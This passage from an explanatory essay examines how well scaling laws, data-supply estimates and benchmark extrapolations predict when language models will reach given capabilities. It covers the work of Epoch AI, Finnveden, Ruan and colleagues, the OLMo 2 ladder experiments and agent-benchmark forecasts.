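The other property is how much extra context helps. The uncertainty about the next token falls towards its final value as n^−γ. If a network quickly learns to use everything within the distance n*, its remaining excess error is the uncertainty at that distance, so

excess error ∝ (n*)^−γ ∝ P^(−γ/(2β)).

On WikiText, the team measured γ = 0.265 and β = 0.94, which gives an exponent of 0.141. On TinyStories, a set of short stories written by AI models, they measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which gives 0.185. The team then trained networks on samples of increasing size, and the measured error fell at close to the predicted rate on both texts. When they used γ and β to rescale the error curves for different context lengths, the curves roughly overlapped, which is a harder test than matching one slope.

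This is good evidence that the power law reflects the structure of language and does not merely fit the results. The derivation also gives a reason why different designs share a slope, as Hestness and colleagues found. Measuring γ still relied on trained networks, because counting long sequences directly would take far too much text, but several kinds of network gave consistent values.

The derivation is less useful for predicting dates, because it gives the slope of the learning curve but not its height or floor. The slope also differs between texts, so English has no single exponent. For WikiText, the predicted exponent is uncertain by 0.025 either way, so halving the excess error could take from 65 to 390 times as much text. The useful distance n* reached only a few tens of tokens in these experiments, and Cagnetta and colleagues leave open whether the same mechanism governs models trained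 on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more. They also suggest that an undiscovered kind of network might learn faster from text, in which case forecasts based on today's slopes would give dates that are too late.

### Faster growth and better methods

From GPT-3 in May 2020 to Grok 4 in July 2025, the compute of the largest training runs grew about 1,600-fold, using the estimates given earlier. It doubled every 5.8 months, or grew roughly fourfold each year. Since much of Grok 4's compute went into practice on checkable problems, Llama 3.1 may be a better endpoint for training on text, and it gives a doubling every 7.2 months. Both doubling times are much longer than the 3.4 months in Branwen's first calculation. Training runs would reach his figure of 2.2 million times GPT-3's compute in 2030 at the faster pace and in early 2033 at the slower one.

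Better methods reduce the compute needed for a given score. Using perplexities on WikiText and the Penn Treebank from 2012 to 2023, *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the requirement halves about every 8 months, with a likely range of 5 to 14. A doubling of compute every 5.8 months combined with a halving of requirements every 8 is equivalent to compute doubling every

1 / (1/5.8 + 1/8) ≈ 3.4 months.

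This happens to be Branwen's original rate. With the slower growth in compute, the combined doubling time is 3.8 months. The two rates put his target in spring 2026 and early 2027. The range for better methods widens this to 2025–2028.

This makes his first date look very accurate, but only as an estimate of when the inputs would become available. More efficient methods can reduce the extra error from limited parameters or text, but the unpredictability of the text itself sets a floor they cannot lower. If that floor is near 1.8 nats per token, or even the 1.7 of the earlier conjecture, no model will reach 0.86 on comparable text.

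Epoch AI's *direct approach* avoids this problem by estimating how close to the floor a model must come before nobody can distinguish its writing from a person's. The estimate uses an ideal judge who knows both the true probabilities of human text and the model's probabilities. While reading human text, the judge gains evidence against the model at an average rate equal to the model's excess error. Odds of 100 to 1 correspond to 4.6 nats of evidence. With the excess of 0.076 nats per token in the table, the judge would reach those odds against Llama 3.1 after about 60 tokens. For the judge to need 1,000 tokens, a model's excess would have to be 0.0046 nats per token.

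By the corrected formula, that takes about 2 × 10³² operations, nearly half a million times the estimate for Grok 4. If training compute grows fourfold a year, a run of that size would come in about 2034, though better methods could bring the date forward. Real readers are far less sensitive than an ideal judge, so such figures are upper bounds on what human-level writing requires. *direct approach* also presents its result as an upper bound, assuming the scaling laws hold over many more orders of magnitude of compute. The formula also requires about 2 × 10¹⁶ training tokens, some 700 times the estimate for all the world's books.

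## What happens to the forecast when text runs short

To keep an ideal judge unsure for 1,000 tokens, a developer would have to train a model on about 2 × 10¹⁶ tokens. Epoch AI estimates that the whole web, including the parts search engines cannot reach, holds only about 3 × 10¹⁵. Premise 3 requires inputs to keep growing until scores reach the target, and text is the input with the clearest limit. A forecaster needs to know when developers will run out of text and what they can use instead.

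### Nine trillion words of good text

*Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Sevilla and colleagues at Epoch AI, 2022) compares the demand for text with the supply. The largest language corpora had reached 2 trillion words by October 2022 and were doubling every 15.8 months. The supply was growing by only about 7% a year, because it depends on how many people use the internet and how much each person writes. If both trends last, demand will eventually overtake supply.

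The date when text runs short depends on which text counts. For language data of any quality, the team expected it to fall between 2030 and 2050. But developers preferred high-quality text, which the team defined as having passed some test of usefulness, such as peer review, editing on Wikipedia or readers' votes on Reddit. In three well-known training corpora, about half the text came from the web, 15–20% from books and 10–20% from scientific papers. Most of the rest was code and news.

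The team estimated how much text digitised books, scientific papers and public code contain, and assumed that these sources make up 30–50% of a good corpus. This gave a stock of 9 trillion words, with a range of 4.6 to 17 trillion. At a share of 40%, about 3.6 trillion of the 9 trillion words come from books, papers and code. If a good corpus needed only 10% of such material, the same sources would be enough for 36 trillion words.

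With this stock, the median date for using up high-quality text was early or mid-2024, depending on how the team projected demand. They did not present this as the date when progress would stop. Their summary, *Will we run out of ML data?* (2022), calls the assumption of unchanged trends unrealistic and, based on a poll of Epoch AI's staff, gives about a 20% chance that a lack of data will significantly slow the growth of training compute by 2040.

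Training runs reached the size the 2022 forecast predicted, and on time. Meta's Llama 3, released in April 2024, was trained on 15 trillion tokens, or about 12 trillion words at Epoch AI's rate of 0.8 words per token. But the forecast underestimated the supply of text, which did not run out, and corpora more than doubled in the following year.

### How the estimate grew thirtyfold

In its 2024 revision, *Will we run out of data?* (Villalobos, Ho and colleagues) drops the recipe. Researchers had since found that carefully filtered web text could beat curated collections. One such web corpus, RefinedWeb, had 5 trillion tokens. Books and papers no longer limited the size of a good corpus, so the new estimate starts from web pages.

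Villalobos and colleagues put Google's index at about 250 billion pages, with an average of 7,000 bytes of plain text per page and 4 bytes per token:

250 billion × 7,000 ÷ 4 ≈ 440 trillion tokens.

Their simulation, which allows for uncertainty in each factor, has a median of 510 trillion and a range from 130 trillion to 2,100 trillion. Much of this is poor text. Based on two filtering experiments, they assume that developers can use 10–40% of it once duplicates are gone. Training on the same text several times then makes it worth two to five times as much. With the middle of each range, the effective stock is

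510 trillion × 0.2 × 3.2 ≈ 320 trillion tokens.

The published figure is about 300 trillion, with a range of 100 to 1,000 trillion.

| | 2022 version | 2024 version |
|---|---|---|
| Usable text | Books, papers and code, with a similar amount of selected web text | Filtered web text |
| Effective stock | About 10 trillion tokens | About 300 trillion tokens, counting repeats |
| Growth of corpora | 1.7 times a year | 2.4 times a year |
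| Median date when demand reaches supply | 2024 | 2028 |

For demand, the team averaged two projections. One extends the historical growth of 2.4 times a year from about 10 trillion tokens in 2024, which takes 4.2 years to reach 400 trillion, the size they expect the stock to have by then. The other projects training compute and allots 20 tokens to each parameter. A run of 5 × 10²⁸ operations, which they expect in 2028, would then use

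√(20/6 × 5 × 10²⁸) ≈ 4.1 × 10¹⁴ tokens,

or about 410 trillion. The combined forecast has an 80% range of 2026 to 2032.

The stock estimate rose thirtyfold while the date moved by only four years, because demand that grows 2.4 times a year rises thirtyfold in 3.9 years. As long as demand keeps growing at that rate, the date is less uncertain than the stock. Epoch AI also gives a faster rate of 3.7 times a year for language corpora, which would bring the date forward to about the start of 2027. The rate in the 2022 version would put the date in 2031.

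Developers can also use up text sooner by training smaller models on more of it. The team calls a model overtrained by a factor of 5 if it is trained on five times the usual 20 tokens per parameter. The projection based on compute alone, with no overtraining, has developers using up the stock in 2030. If they overtrain their largest models fivefold, that moves to 2027, and if they do so a hundredfold, to 2025. A simple model of profits suggests that hundredfold overtraining might be profitable.

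Qwen3 came close to the hundredfold case in April 2025, with about 80 times the usual ratio. Its 36 trillion tokens were only about an eighth of the effective stock because Alibaba used far less compute than the largest runs did. At the same ratio, a run with Grok 4's estimated compute would have needed about 365 trillion tokens.

### Disclosed corpora stopped following the trend

The 2024 forecast of demand was accurate for a year. With growth of 2.4 times a year, Llama 3's 15 trillion tokens would become 36 trillion by April 2025, the size of Qwen3's corpus. Another year of that growth would give 86 trillion by April 2026. But Z.ai trained GLM-5, released in February 2026, on 28.5 trillion tokens, up from 23 trillion for an earlier model, according to Hugging Face's *GLM-5*. The Decoder reports 33 trillion for the larger DeepSeek-V4 model. Even DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash's 45 trillion tokens,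 which include images, are only about half of the predicted 86 trillion.

Leading American laboratories keep the sizes of their training corpora secret, so those corpora may have grown faster. Epoch AI's list of training runs gives 150 trillion tokens for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, released in August 2025, but this figure looks like it was calculated from an estimate of compute.

The disclosed corpora stalled far below 300 trillion tokens, but they may have reached the limit of convenient web text. Common Crawl, the free archive of web pages from which most public corpora come, contains about 130 trillion tokens by Epoch AI's 2024 estimate. If 10–40% of that is usable, it supplies 13 to 52 trillion tokens before any repetition. The largest disclosed corpora of 2025 and 2026 fall in this range. Developers may have run out of convenient text, or they may have found better uses for their compute.

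Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of leading language models has kept growing, by about fivefold a year since 2020. Grok 4, the largest run it knows of, used a hundredth of the 5 × 10²⁸ operations forecast in 2024 for 2028. At that pace, another hundredfold increase would take 2.9 years, until mid-2028. Compute is therefore on schedule for the forecast, but disclosed text is behind.

### What a fixed amount of text does to the date

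If the supply of text is fixed, more compute can reduce prediction error only so far. Training on 300 trillion tokens leaves an excess error of about 0.0105 nats per token even with unlimited parameters, according to the corrected formula from Besiroglu and colleagues. At that level, an ideal judge would identify the model's writing after about 440 tokens. To go unidentified for 1,000 tokens, the model would need an excess error of no more than 0.0046, but even 1,000 trillion training tokens, the top of Epoch AI's range, would leave 0.0068. The training run that compute growth would allow in about 2034 would therefore miss its target unless better methods or other data made up the difference.

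These figures extrapolate the formula to a corpus 600 times the size of the largest one used to fit it, but they show that a forecast may no longer give a date if one input stops growing.

After the text ran out, developers could still make progress by enlarging their networks while training on the same corpus. Villalobos and colleagues calculate that compute could grow up to a hundredfold this way before the gains level off. At fivefold growth a year, that would allow about three more years of progress.

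### Stretching the text that exists

Repeating text is the simplest substitute for new text. Villalobos and colleagues cite Muennighoff and colleagues, who found that repetition and added program code could make up for a loss of up to 75% of the text. In the same experiments, the greatest possible gain from repetition was 3 to 15 times the original text. Villalobos and colleagues cap the gain at 5 times, because the model learns less from each further pass and developers usually make only one to four passes. They also cite Marion and colleagues, who found that repeating the best tenth of a web corpus worked as well as adding the rest.

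Repeating text keeps the old trend going for a limited time. A fivefold gain covers 1.8 years of growth at 2.4 times a year. The stock of 300 trillion tokens already includes that gain, so a forecaster who adds repetition to the stock counts it twice.

More efficient training could help for longer. EMO outperformed OLMoE after training on a fifth as many tokens of the same data. Better methods also keep reducing the compute needed for a given performance, though Villalobos and colleagues don't know how much of this reduction comes from using less text. If most of it does, efficiency could offset the shortage and preserve the trend.

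### Text written by models

Models can produce text faster than people can. In early 2024, OpenAI's models were reportedly writing 100 billion words a day, or 36.5 trillion a year. By comparison, Villalobos and colleagues calculate that ten million people hired to type 40 words a minute for eight hours a day would write 70 trillion words in a year, and their wages would total hundreds of billions of dollars.

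Experiments with training models on generated text have given mixed results. When researchers repeatedly train models on the output of earlier models, the text they produce can become more uniform and less like human writing. Mixing in human text reduces the damage. Generated data works best where a program can check it, as in mathematics and programming. Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry, for example, learned entirely from generated attempts at geometry problems. This success may not extend to ordinary prose, which is harder to check.

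DeepSeek filtered mass-produced machine text out of the web pages it used for DeepSeek-V4, according to The Decoder. Alibaba, however, had its own models write part of Qwen3's corpus. A developer who generates text on purpose can choose the subject and discard poor results, which isn't possible with machine text already online.

Generated tokens count towards library-scale training, so they can extend the trend in corpus size indefinitely. They don't extend the trend in prediction error in the same way, because the scaling laws relate that error to the amount of human text. A model's own writing adds little to what the model has already learned about how people write. A forecaster would need to measure how useful generated tokens are, and developers often don't disclose how many they use. *synthetic pretraining tracker*, a researcher's table of models, lists several such figures for Mistral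 Large 2 as undisclosed.

### Images, video and private messages

The 2024 estimate counts an image, or a second of video, as about 30 tokens, which puts the web's images at 300 trillion tokens and its video at 1,350 trillion. The team concluded that this was too little to prevent a shortage. *AI in 2030*, a September 2025 Epoch AI report commissioned by Google DeepMind, instead suggests that other media might increase the public stock tenfold or more, enough to last until 2030 at past growth rates. It keeps the estimate for human text at 100 to 1,000 trillion tokens and still projects that training runs will be able to use all of it before 2030.

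Developers have begun to train on media other than text. Moonshot AI trained Kimi K2.5 on about 15 trillion mixed visual and text tokens, according to Recode China AI's *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up*. Villalobos and colleagues cite experiments in which some media and text helped each other when researchers trained on equal amounts of both. But nobody can convert a second of video into a fixed number of useful words, and *AI in 2030* acknowledges that the equivalence is unclear. Adding these tokens to a corpus therefore raises its token count without establishing that language skill will also improve.

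Private messages would be closer to ordinary text. Villalobos and colleagues estimate that social media platforms and messaging apps each hold about 1,000 trillion tokens. Using all of this would delay the shortage by only a year and a half. It would also seriously breach users' privacy, and no single company holds it all.

### Practice instead of reading

Reinforcement learning on checkable problems needs much less human text. The model attempts a problem many times, a program checks the answers, and training makes the steps that led to correct answers more likely. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek used only tens of millions of tokens of human problems and solutions to train its R1 model this way. The model generated trillions of tokens of attempts from these, or very roughly 100,000 for every human token.

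A new version of a model may now involve no new pretraining. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* explains that the model has the same base as GLM-5.2 but much more post-training. Its pretraining corpus did not grow, so a chart of corpus size against time would show no progress between the two versions.

The shift to reinforcement learning begins a new trend that we cannot forecast from older data. Scaling laws for pretraining describe how a network's error in predicting human text falls as it trains on more of it. Reinforcement learning rewards correct answers, and a model can get better at solving problems without getting better at predicting what people write. Past perplexity scores therefore don't show how fast these gains will come. Results from reinforcement learning might, but they cover only a few years.

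The method's reach is also uncertain. *AI in 2030* raises the possibility that models can only generate what reflects their existing training and that important abilities lie outside it, and cites some early evidence of this limit. Many language tasks, such as judging whether a letter of condolence is tactful, have no answer that a program can check. Another model can judge the answers, but its judgments are less certain than a passed software test.

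### Whether the shortage has slowed progress

One reason to expect a slowdown is that much past progress depended on more text. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues attributed about half of the previous four years' improvement in language models to larger corpora. Their co-author Besiroglu told Fortune in 2024 that there was "a serious bottleneck here". Elon Musk has since claimed that developers have exhausted all human data, and OpenAI cofounder Ilya Sutskever has spoken of "peak data". OpenMined's *No, AI hasn’t run out of data* disputes this, pointing out that almost all language models have drawn on the public web. Musk's claim is too strong if it means all human text, since the largest disclosed corpora are much smaller than Epoch AI's estimate of the usable stock of text.

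Models kept improving after disclosed corpora levelled off, which is the argument against a slowdown. GLM-5 became the top open model on the Artificial Analysis index in February 2026, with fewer training tokens than Qwen3 had used ten months earlier. This is good evidence that developers can make progress without a larger corpus, but it doesn't show that text no longer matters. GLM-5 also had nearly twice as many active parameters as the largest Qwen3 model, and it might have been even better with twice the text.

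## From prediction error to test scores

GLM-5 led the open models on an index of test scores, but scaling laws only describe how well a model predicts text. To forecast when models will reach a given test score, a forecaster needs a second relation, between prediction error and the share of questions a model answers correctly. Premise 2 requires this relation to be regular too. It might not be, since a small drop in error could add many correct answers at one level of skill and none at another.

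### GPT-3's scores plotted against its error

When OpenAI introduced GPT-3, it published test results for eight versions of different sizes. In *Extrapolating GPT-N performance*, Lukas Finnveden (2020) used these results to estimate how far developers would have to scale up such models to approach the maximum score on every test.

He first put the tests on a common scale. On a quiz with four options, guessing earns 25%, so a score of 40% is less impressive than it looks. The rescaled score is

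(score − chance) / (maximum − chance).

If the maximum is 100%, a score of 40% becomes (40 − 25) / (100 − 25) = 0.2. Finnveden partly guessed the maximum. For tests with a known human score, he set it about 5% above that score. For translation, he had no good data and picked a figure somewhat arbitrarily.

Finnveden then plotted the scores against each model's prediction error rather than its size. OpenAI had trained all eight models on 300 billion tokens, more than was efficient for the smaller ones according to the scaling laws of the time. The small models were therefore unusually good for their size, and a curve fitted to size would have understated the benefit of larger models. Plotting against error avoids this problem under what Finnveden calls his crucial assumption, that two models with the same error do equally well on tests, even if one is small and trained on a lot of text and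 the other is large and trained on little.

He fitted both a straight line and an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid, to the points for most categories of test. An S-curve suits a score with a minimum and a maximum, because a model starts at chance, improves quickly once it picks up useful patterns, and slows down near the maximum. Noisy results from the lower half of an S-curve do not show where its midpoint is, so he fixed the ends at 0 and 100% and the steepest point at 50%. He expected the straight lines to be too optimistic above 90%, and thought the S-curves were more likely to be too pessimistic than too optimistic.

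The final step uses a scaling law from Kaplan and colleagues to convert error back into the number of parameters (N) and tokens (D) needed to reach it. The compute (C) then follows from the rule C ≈ 6 × N × D. Under the scaling law, compute grows as the 1.74th power of model size, so 10,000 times the compute is enough to train a model about 200 times larger.

Most of the 11 categories improved at similar rates along nearly straight lines. Finnveden concluded that scores close to the maximum would require at least 1,000 times as much compute, which would have cost about $1 billion in 2020. He thought it more likely than not that 100,000 to a million times as much would be enough, at a cost of $100 billion to $1 trillion. Better methods might reduce this about tenfold, even allowing for a possible shortage of text.

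Converting these amounts of compute into dates again requires a growth rate. From GPT-3 to Grok 4, the compute used in the largest training runs grew roughly fourfold a year. At that pace, his main range corresponds to late 2028 to mid-2030, or early 2027 to late 2028 with the tenfold reduction.

### Arithmetic, jumbled words and trick questions

Three categories did not fit the pattern. Scores on arithmetic and on word puzzles that involve rearranging letters stayed flat across the smaller models, then rose steeply. The third category was ANLI, a test of whether a statement is consistent with a description. People wrote its questions in three rounds, each time trying to fool a model trained on the earlier questions. Scores on ANLI had barely begun to rise even with the full-sized GPT-3.

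Finnveden suspected that arithmetic and word puzzles are narrow tasks that become easy once a model learns the trick. The tokenizer may also contribute, because the model must work out which letters or digits each token contains before it can rearrange or add them.

Whether average progress looks steady or accelerating can depend on how a forecaster weights these tasks. OpenAI's own chart, which averaged all the tests equally, showed progress speeding up sharply for the largest models. Ten of those tests were arithmetic, while a typical category had four or five, so arithmetic counted about twice as much as a typical category. When Finnveden gave each category the same weight, most of the acceleration disappeared. But his weighting counts SuperGLUE, a standard suite of eight tests, no more than a single test of word analogies.

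### What PaLM and GPT-4 added

Finnveden added Google's PaLM to his chart in April 2022, keeping the curves he had fitted to GPT-3. PaLM has 540 billion parameters and was trained on 780 billion tokens. Its scores were on the curve for common-sense reasoning and reading, above it for SuperGLUE, and below it for factual questions, sentence completion and working out what a pronoun refers to. The average was almost exactly on the curve.

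In May 2023 he added PaLM 2 and GPT-4, and replaced the scaling law with the one from Hoffmann and colleagues, which predicts faster progress for the same compute. He took PaLM 2's size from a leaked report. Its pattern was much the same as PaLM's. OpenAI had published GPT-4's results on only four of the more than 20 tests he used. GPT-4 scored above the curve on school science questions, below it on pronouns and on reading questions that involve arithmetic, and about on it for everyday situations. Its average across the four was on trend.

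This is a mild success for the method. Techniques had improved since 2020, so newer models should have done better than curves based on GPT-3, and Finnveden noted that being on trend might mean being slightly below it. The updates also cover only a small part of his extrapolation. PaLM used about 8 times GPT-3's compute and GPT-4 about 65 times, while his forecast began at a thousand times.

The choice of target also matters a great deal near the top of an S-curve. In discussing the 2023 chart, Finnveden estimated that reaching an average of 90% of the maximum would take about ten times more compute, and reaching 95% about a thousand times more. Raising the target from 90% to 95% therefore requires about a hundredfold increase in compute, which adds almost three years to the forecast if compute grows fivefold a year.

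### A backtest on 36 models

Finnveden had only eight models from one developer. Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), by David Owen, covers 11 model designs at 36 sizes, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. It uses results from MMLU and from BIG-Bench, a large and varied collection of language tasks.

Owen used a scaling law to estimate each model's error from its parameters and training tokens. He expressed the error as scaled compute, the least compute that could achieve it with the best split between parameters and text. This puts small models trained on a lot of text on the same scale as large models trained on little. He then fitted S-curves to the weaker models' test scores and checked them against the stronger models he had left out.

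For BIG-Bench Hard, a selection of the more difficult tasks, the average error was 6 percentage points when the curve was extrapolated over a tenfold increase in compute, and it grew with further extrapolation. The method also needed some models that had begun to improve on the task, because a curve fitted only to models with scores near the bottom gives little indication of when a steep rise will begin.

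The faster a test's scores rise with compute, the less a 6-point error shifts the forecast date. Suppose compute grows fivefold a year and a test is in its steep phase, with scores rising 25 points for each tenfold increase in compute. An error of 6 points then corresponds to 1.7 times the compute, or about four months. Near the ceiling, where a tenfold increase might add only 5 points, the same error corresponds to 16 times the compute, or 21 months. Backtests measure error in points, so they can understate the uncertainty about when a high score will be reached.

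Epoch AI also put the human level on BIG-Bench at 80% and forecast when models would exceed it. If trends continued, they would do so at around 6 × 10²⁵ operations of scaled compute, with a 90% chance of doing so by 5 × 10²⁶. If compute grows fivefold a year, it takes about 16 months to get from the first figure to the second.

Individual tasks were much harder to predict. The error was below 10% for more than half of them but far larger for some, especially among multiple-choice tasks. The forecasts were still better than chance or a simple average for each task.

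### Why averages are easier to forecast

Part of the reason is that errors cancel. Suppose that a forecaster's error on any one task has two independent sources. One, typically 5 points, is common to all tasks, for example because the models are generally better than expected. The other, typically 14 points, is peculiar to the task. The typical error on a single task is

√(5² + 14²) ≈ 15 points,

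but on the average of 25 tasks it is

√(5² + 14²/25) ≈ 6 points.

Adding more tasks reduces the second source further but never removes the first, so a large test suite doesn't protect a forecaster from a general change in the pace of progress.

Averaging also hides jumps on individual tasks. If each of 25 tasks went from complete failure to complete success at a different level of compute, the average would climb in steps of 4 points and look fairly smooth. A forecaster could predict the average well without knowing which task a model would master next.

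Premise 2 therefore holds reasonably well for broad averages over short distances, but much less well for particular skills. This matters because general language competence requires a model to cope across subjects and situations. A forecaster may correctly predict an average score of 80% without knowing whether the model will be fairly good at every task or fail completely at a fifth of them.

### Abilities that seem to appear suddenly

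In 2022, Wei and colleagues argued that some abilities are emergent, meaning that they appear in large models but not in small ones and are hard to predict from the small ones. If this is right, a forecaster can have an excellent scaling law for prediction error and still be surprised by what the next model can do.

Critics replied in 2023 that the scoring could create the jump. Many tests give credit only if the whole answer is right. If a model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets an answer of n tokens right with probability pⁿ.

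| Probability of getting each token right | Whole answer right, 5 tokens | Whole answer right, 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 80% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% |

When the model's accuracy per token rises from 50% to 80%, its score on ten-token answers rises by only 11 points. A further rise of 15 points, to 95%, raises the score by 49. Steady improvement per token therefore looks like a long failure followed by a breakthrough in the test scores.

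The critics' argument helps a forecaster, who can track the probability of each token and calculate test scores from it. But the jump in scores is still important, because someone who needs a correct sum can't use one with only nine of its ten digits right. The ability that matters to users may therefore really arrive quickly.

Multiple-choice tests have a different problem. In one common format, a program takes the probability a model gives each possible answer, adjusts it for the answer's length, and counts the answer with the highest result as the model's choice. One question in HellaSwag, a test about everyday situations, describes a woman with a bucket and a dog trying to avoid a bath. The correct ending is that she gets the dog wet and it runs away again.

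Suppose that, after this adjustment, a model gives this ending a probability of 0.002 and the best wrong ending 0.001, so it answers correctly. A larger model gives them 0.003 and 0.004. The surprisal of the right ending has fallen from 9.0 bits to 8.4, but the larger model answers wrongly. The score depends on the probability of specific wrong answers, which can't be determined from a model's average error on ordinary text. This may be why some of Epoch AI's largest errors were on multiple-choice tasks.

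The format of a question can also determine whether an ability seems to improve gradually or appear suddenly. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, distinguish the format just described from one in which the prompt lists the options and the model has to name a letter. Progress is visible in the first format across a wide range of model sizes, but in the second, models show no ability until they have several billion parameters.

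Another explanation is that researchers had tested too few models. When five models are spread over many orders of magnitude of compute, none may fall on the steep part of a smooth curve, so the curve looks like a jump. Testing this explanation requires many more models than any one developer has trained.

### Predicting one test from others

*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) got around this by using models that other people had already trained. It covers 77 models from 21 families, where a family is a set of models that a developer built in the same way at different sizes. Compute is a poor measure of ability across families, since some developers get much more out of it than others. The researchers therefore looked for a better measure in the models' scores on eight standard tests.

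They used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum of scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum that captures as much as possible of what remains, and so on. The first sum alone accounts for nearly 80% of the variation, and the first three together account for about 97%. The first measures general ability, the second emphasises mathematics and code, and the third mostly reflects programming.

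The method then has two parts. Within family f, the ability S of a model with training compute C is

S = θ × log C + ν,

where θ and ν describe how efficiently that family converts compute into ability. The score on a new test is an S-curve in S, with the same curve for every family. A forecaster can therefore fit the curve to all the models together.

The first relation is very regular, with an R² above 0.9 in every family. A high R² is weaker evidence of regularity for a family like Llama 2, which has only three sizes, because a straight line can easily pass close to three points. The slopes differ widely. Ten times the compute raised the measure of general ability by 0.52 in Llama 2 and by 0.13 in OPT, another series of models from Meta.

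The team tested the method on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent. They fitted the curves to weaker models and used them to predict the performance of stronger ones. For the two arithmetic tasks, they lowered the cut-off between weaker and stronger models to a quarter of the usual compute, because otherwise too many of the weaker models would already have mastered the tasks. The table converts their results into typical errors in percentage points (root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight).

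| Task | Error when predicting from compute | Error when predicting from other tests |
|---|---|---|
| Unscrambling words | 11 | 6 |
| Questions in Persian | 14 | 6 |
| Subtracting three-digit numbers | 25 | 11 |
| Multiplying two-digit numbers | 35 | 10 |

With this many models, the jumps turned out to be steep but smooth curves. Using models that scored only slightly above chance, the team could often predict where the rise would come. They published their curves in May 2024 and checked them that September against 20 newer models, including Llama 3.1 405B, and the predictions were accurate. This is strong evidence that these abilities can be predicted, though an error of 10 points on a steep curve is still considerable.

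Ruan and colleagues also predicted scores on two tests of agents, which are models that carry out tasks over many steps. The typical errors were only 1.5 and 6 points. But the only held-out models were GPT-4 and Claude 2 for one test and GPT-4 for the other, so chance could account for much of this accuracy.

Their curves also show how much a model's score depends on how researchers prompt it. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, they compared models that answered directly with models prompted to write out their reasoning first. By the fitted curves, a model that would get half the problems right with written reasoning gets only 14% right without it. Reaching 50% by answering directly takes about 46 times as much compute, measured on the scale of the Llama 2 family. A forecaster who had extended the scores for direct answers would therefore have predicted a date years too late,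 and could not have foreseen the error from any scaling law for prediction error.

The method's main limitation for predicting when a milestone will be reached is that someone has to train a new model and run the standard tests on it before the forecaster can estimate its score on another test. Any contamination in the standard tests would also affect the measure of ability, and the team did not correct for it.

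### Small models as a ladder

Forecasting is easier for a developer who is about to train a large model, because the developer can first train small ones in the same way. Bhagia and colleagues, most of them at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, did this for two models in the institute's OLMo 2 series, one with 7 billion parameters and 4 trillion training tokens, and the other with 13 billion parameters and 5 trillion tokens.

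They trained 16 small models, which they call a ladder, in four sizes from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters. They trained each size on four amounts of text, from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. Training the ladder took less than 1% of the compute used for the two large models together.

The team then predicted accuracy on each test in two steps. They first predicted the task error, using the same formula that Hoffmann and colleagues had fitted to general text. Task error is measured in bits per byte and is higher when the model assigns lower probability to the test's correct answers. They then converted task error into accuracy with an S-curve. For this second step they used about 1,400 snapshots of the small models taken during training, since a partly trained model also has a task error and an accuracy.

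The results for the larger model, in percent of questions answered correctly, were:

| Test | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 51.3 | 51.6 |
| PIQA | 82.1 | 83.0 |
| Social IQa | 59.9 | 61.6 |
| HellaSwag | 85.3 | 83.2 |
| CommonsenseQA | 77.6 | 74.1 |
| OpenBookQA | 44.9 | 48.6 |
| ARC-Easy | 77.2 | 87.2 |
| ARC-Challenge | 52.7 | 63.8 |

The average error is 4.2 points when compute increases about 200 times from the ladder model that used the most. This is smaller than the 6 points that Owen at Epoch AI found over a tenfold increase, but the tasks differ, and Owen had to compare models that many developers had built in different ways.

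The failures are large. On ARC-Challenge, a set of difficult school science questions, the prediction for the 13-billion-parameter model was nine points below what the smaller model scored. The first step predicted too high a task error, and the second gave too low an accuracy for any given task error, so the errors compounded. Scores on the two ARC tests also varied more between neighbouring snapshots, which makes them harder to predict by any method.

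The choice of tests also makes the method look somewhat better than it is. Bhagia and colleagues left out two of the suite's ten tests because the small models' scores on them did not improve steadily with scale. This is sensible for a developer who wants reliable predictions, but for premise 2 the two omissions count as evidence against regularity.

A ladder predicts what a particular training recipe will achieve at a larger scale. It doesn't account for better recipes, so its forecasts for a model several years away would probably be too low. To forecast a date, a forecaster has to include improvements in methods, and the simplest way is to extrapolate the trend in benchmark scores over time.

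### From release date to rating to score

*Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) compares six ways of forecasting the best score at a given time. Two predict the test score directly from either training compute or release date, using an S-curve. The other four first predict a general measure of ability with a straight line, then convert that measure to a test score with an S-curve.

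One of their general measures is the first of the weighted sums that Ruan and colleagues used. The other is a rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people choose which of two models' answers they prefer. The site turns these choices into Elo ratings, which are also used in chess and rise more for beating a strong opponent than a weak one. Elo ratings have no maximum, whereas a sum of test scores stops rising once models have mastered all the tests in it.

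For the backtest, the team took 38 models and six tests, put the models in order of release and divided them into four groups. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and so on. They counted only frontier models, which no model with an earlier date or less compute had beaten. The typical errors, in percentage points, were:

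| Input | Straight to the score | Through the Elo rating | Through the weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute | 11.9 | 19.7 | 10.5 |
| Release date | 12.5 | 9.5 | 8.2 |

Using a general measure as an intermediate step cut the error by a quarter to a third when the input was the release date. When the input was compute, one of the two measures made the predictions much worse. The frontier contains few models, so small differences in the table mean little.

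Compute has a causal effect on a model's ability, but the date did better at the frontier because there it reflects both growing compute and better methods. Like Barnett's lines, though, a forecast based on the date gives no warning if either trend slows. When the team used each quantity alone to predict the scores of all models, the date was the worst predictor, with an error of 14.6 points compared with 10.2 for compute and 6.8 for the weighted sum, because developers release weak models as well as strong ones in any month.

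Pimpale and colleagues then predicted Elo ratings from dates and scores from Elo ratings, because nearly every leading model has a public rating. They applied this method to three tests of agents, including SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems checked by people. They predicted that the success rate on SWE-bench Verified in January 2026 would be 54% with a simple set-up and 87% with the best available one.

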